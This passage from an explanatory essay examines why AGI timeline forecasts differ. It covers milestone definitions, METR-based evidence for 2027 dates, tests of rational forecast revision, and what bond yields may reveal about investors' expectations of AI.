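|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July | Weakly general AI | None | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, July | General AI, including the robot task | None | November 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
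| Sentinel, November | Superhuman AI | No slowdown or catastrophe, in the earlier forecast | About 2028 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, April–May | Same | Same | 2050 |

### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Changing the milestone can move a forecast date by a few years or by several decades. The two Metaculus medians are about three years apart. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues report, the dates for two milestones are 69 years apart, at 2047 and 2116. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may mean when they talk about AI timelines, from the first system with a particular ability to human extinction.

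But definitions don't explain why LEAP's date is the latest, because its milestone isn't the hardest. An AI much better than the best person at every cognitive task would also beat a 90th-percentile accountant at accounting. A consistent forecaster should therefore expect LEAP's AGI to arrive no later than Sentinel's superhuman AI, unless the superhuman system is too expensive, stays inside a company, or fails to convince the panel. Those obstacles might delay LEAP's milestone by a few years, but a 20-year delay is unlikely.

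The assumptions explain some of the gap. Suppose Ana gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development down, and 10% if somebody does. If she thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance, her overall forecast is 45%. She can agree with the AI Futures Project and still think the milestone will probably not arrive by the end of 2027.

The LEAP survey also closed six months before the AI Futures Project published its new dates. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, with a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November he thought 2027 was likely, about a year earlier. If LEAP's experts moved their forecasts five years earlier in response to the same news, their median would still be 2045.

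Most of the 20-year gap therefore looks like real disagreement about AI. People also disagree when they answer identical questions, as Sentinel's medians of 2030 and 2050 show. Other disagreements are small. Mowshowitz, for example, uses the AI Futures Project's milestone and puts the chance of reaching it in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

LEAP's experts may also expect AI to transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. On average they gave a 35% chance to level 9 or 10, although the median expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough that a forecast of AGI in 2050 shouldn't be taken to mean that little will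 change before then.

### The evidence behind the 2027 dates

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, described earlier. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the speedup. From these estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8). They then used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

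| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Simulate many futures and keep those with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

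The forecasts are close together but not independent. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, so a mistake in the company's data or in METR's interpretation of it could move several of them at once.

Another weakness of the simulation is that it keeps only the model's rare, fast futures. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the fastest in the group, the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. If the speed-up looked unlikely because the model is wrong, those futures may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the low probability but could not reach a strong conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because progress was then accelerating less quickly than in most of the futures they had kept.

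At the low end of METR's range, a 1.3-fold acceleration, the same arithmetic gives an AI speed-up of only about 1.2, which would be much weaker evidence for 2027.

### What revisions can show before the outcome

Researchers can test whether a forecaster revises their forecasts reasonably without knowing who will turn out to be right. The change a forecaster expects in their own forecast should always average zero. Suppose Ana gives a milestone a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2030. If she expects next year's news to raise her forecast to 50% on average, she should say 50% now.

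A forecaster may be more likely to lower her forecast than to raise it. She could have a 90% chance of lowering it by 2 points and a 10% chance of raising it by 18, which averages zero. But if she expects the average change to be above or below zero, she isn't using everything she knows.

Augenblick and Rabin, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), derived a test of how much forecasts should move. If a rational forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of all the changes in the forecast, including the final jump to 0 or 1, should add up to p(1 − p) on average.

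For Ana, that is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Suppose next year's news is equally likely to move her forecast to 60% or 20%, and she learns the answer after that.

| Next forecast | Outcome | Chance of this path | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | 30% | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 |
| 60% | No | 20% | 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 |
| 20% | Yes | 10% | 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 |
| 20% | No | 40% | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 |

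The four sums average 0.24 when weighted by their probabilities. If Ana's forecast instead swung between 20% and 60% after every exciting or disappointing product launch, each swing would add 0.16, so two swings would exceed that average. A single large total is weak evidence of a mistake, since the third path reaches 0.68 without one. If her totals were regularly large across many independent questions, that would suggest she overreacts to news.

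The rule also applies to forecasts that have not resolved. On average, the squared movement so far should equal the fall in p(1 − p) so far. A forecaster who keeps revising a forecast without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise.

### Why a moving date is harder to judge

AGI forecasters usually publish a median date, and median dates can move predictably even when the forecaster is rational. Suppose that, until a milestone happens, it has a 10% chance of happening each year. The median date is always about 6.6 years away, so it moves a year later every year until the milestone arrives.

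On Metaculus' easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the median forecast in December 2024 was 11 December 2026. By July 2026 the median date was about nine months later, in September 2027, but the expected wait had fallen from two years to about 14 months.

Median dates can also exaggerate a small change of opinion. In the AI researchers' survey, the median for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116 in a year. If the probability researchers assign rises by only one percentage point every five years around those dates, a 10-point change would move the median by 50 years.

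Most well-known forecasters who published more than one AGI date moved their forecasts earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Lifland's median went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. He attributed the July change to corrections to the group's model and to METR's finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down. He attributed the November change to intermediate results from the group's next model. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote that it had seemed plausible that METR's 50% horizon would reach eight hours by then. Progress had instead been only somewhat faster than usual, with no very large jumps.

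The next revisions instead moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

These reversals look less like overreaction when expressed as probabilities, because the changes are smaller. The table shows the median for the harder Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on five dates, including one reading preserved by Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

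| Reading | Median date | Approximate chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | 44% |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 52% |
| November 2025 | June 2033 | 37% |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 40% |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | 51% |

The probabilities for the first two readings are linear interpolations between the quartiles Metaculus published. The November and March figures are rougher because they are based on the assumption that the forecasts had the same shape as in December 2024.

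The squared changes add up to about 0.04, well below the 0.25 that a forecast starting at 44% should average by the time it resolves. But p(1 − p) did not fall over the 19 months, so a rational forecaster would, on average, have moved less than 0.04. This suggests overreaction, but one series of five readings is far too little evidence to establish it. The participants also changed, and newcomers can move the median without anyone revising a forecast.

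The LEAP panel avoids that last problem because the institute can compare the same people's answers. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the question about AI's impact in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the Richter-style scale and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed little; 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much. The higher averages don't show that the panel had been biased, because everyone saw the same nine months of news and their revisions therefore count as little more than one observation.

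Forecasters can also react too slowly. Mowshowitz argues that many people who moved their dates after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described rapid internal progress. If so, the direction of the revisions was predictable. Companies have an incentive to exaggerate, so some people had a reason to wait for METR. But Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Events they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months, so ignoring their statements would have been a mistake.

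Some apparent revisions are changes in the question. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had decided to forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically possible. Some of its forecasters had previously allowed for slowdowns, so part of the move to earlier dates may come from the new assumption. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group objected to substantial errors in newspaper reports about its revisions. One source of confusion was the difference between the most likely year and the median, which can be much later if a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

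### Does short-run accuracy identify the best long-run forecasters?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found no sign that people who forecast the next few years well share a view of the distant future. The correlations between participants' accuracy so far and their forecasts of various catastrophic risks were all close to zero. If the more accurate forecasters had shared a view, it would have deserved more trust.

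This doesn't show that skill is irrelevant to long-range forecasting. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little difference in accuracy to compare. Luck also weakens the measured correlation between skill and other traits. If the true correlation between skill and a certain view of AI risk were 0.25, but luck accounted for 70% of the variation in measured accuracy, the measured correlation would average only 0.25 × √0.3, or 0.14. That would be hard to distinguish from chance, which can easily produce a correlation of up to 0.15 in either direction with 169 participants.

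The tournament also compared forecasters' accuracy with their views about catastrophe, not with their dates for AGI. Two people can both expect AGI in 2035 and disagree about whether it will be dangerous.

Benchmark forecasts are more relevant to AGI, but they have a similar weakness. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. But forecasters disagree about how much benchmark scores mean. Epoch AI considers this an important difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize, and a perfect record on benchmark questions would not settle it.

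The best test of long-run views is a question that people with different views answer differently. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If Bostrom does so, that would be strong evidence for the experts. By the same arithmetic as in the Olympiad bet, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should then trust the experts nine times as much as the superforecasters. If he doesn't, that person should trust the superforecasters only about 1.09 times as much as the experts.

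### What interest rates might reveal

Investors might also reveal what they expect from AI without being asked. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that the best evidence of these expectations is long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings.

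A standard formula for the real interest rate, with an extra term for extinction, is

r = ρ + θg + h

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, θ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1, g is 2% and h is zero, the interest rate is 3%. Expected growth of 10% a year would raise it to 11%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise it from 3% to 8%.

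Investors are unlikely to be certain of either outcome. Suppose they think that AI has a probability q of making an extra dollar practically worthless to them, through either abundance or extinction, by the time a bond pays out in T years. The bond is then worth 1 − q times its usual price, which raises its yearly yield by about −ln(1 − q) / T.

| Chance that the money will be worthless | Added yield, 10-year bond | Added yield, 30-year bond |
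|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that real rates in January 2023 were too low for investors to be expecting either outcome within 30 years. They also found that countries with higher expected growth tended to have higher real rates, which supports the relationship their argument relies on. The argument is strongest against the claim that investors are confident AI will soon transform the economy. It can't rule out that they see a 10% chance of this over 30 years, because government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide a change of 0.4 percentage points in real rates.

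Someone who expects extinction can benefit from being right by borrowing money and spending it now, unlike the Yes buyers in the Manifold extinction market described earlier.

The argument has several weak points. Investors may not have thought about AI, and the few who expect it to transform the economy may not have enough money to move the bond market. AI could also lower interest rates if workers who fear losing their jobs save more, even while the economy grows. People who become rich might still value extra money highly if AI creates expensive new treatments that let them live longer.

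AGI might not cause explosive growth. More than half of the LEAP experts who answered both surveys thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely resemble that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity. An investor who shared that view could expect AGI soon and see no reason to demand much higher interest. Low rates are therefore better evidence about expected economic effects than about when AGI will arrive.

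In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 to reduce the effect of other influences. Long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or considered extreme outcomes, such as extinction or an economy without scarcity, less likely.

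Under Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument, yields should have risen if the releases had made investors expect transformative AI sooner. But bond prices respond to surprises, so an impressive release could still bring yields down if investors had expected an even better model. The sample of major releases is also small, and other economic news can affect yields over several weeks. METR's assessment of Anthropic might be a better event to study than a model release, because published forecasts show that it revealed faster progress than people had expected.
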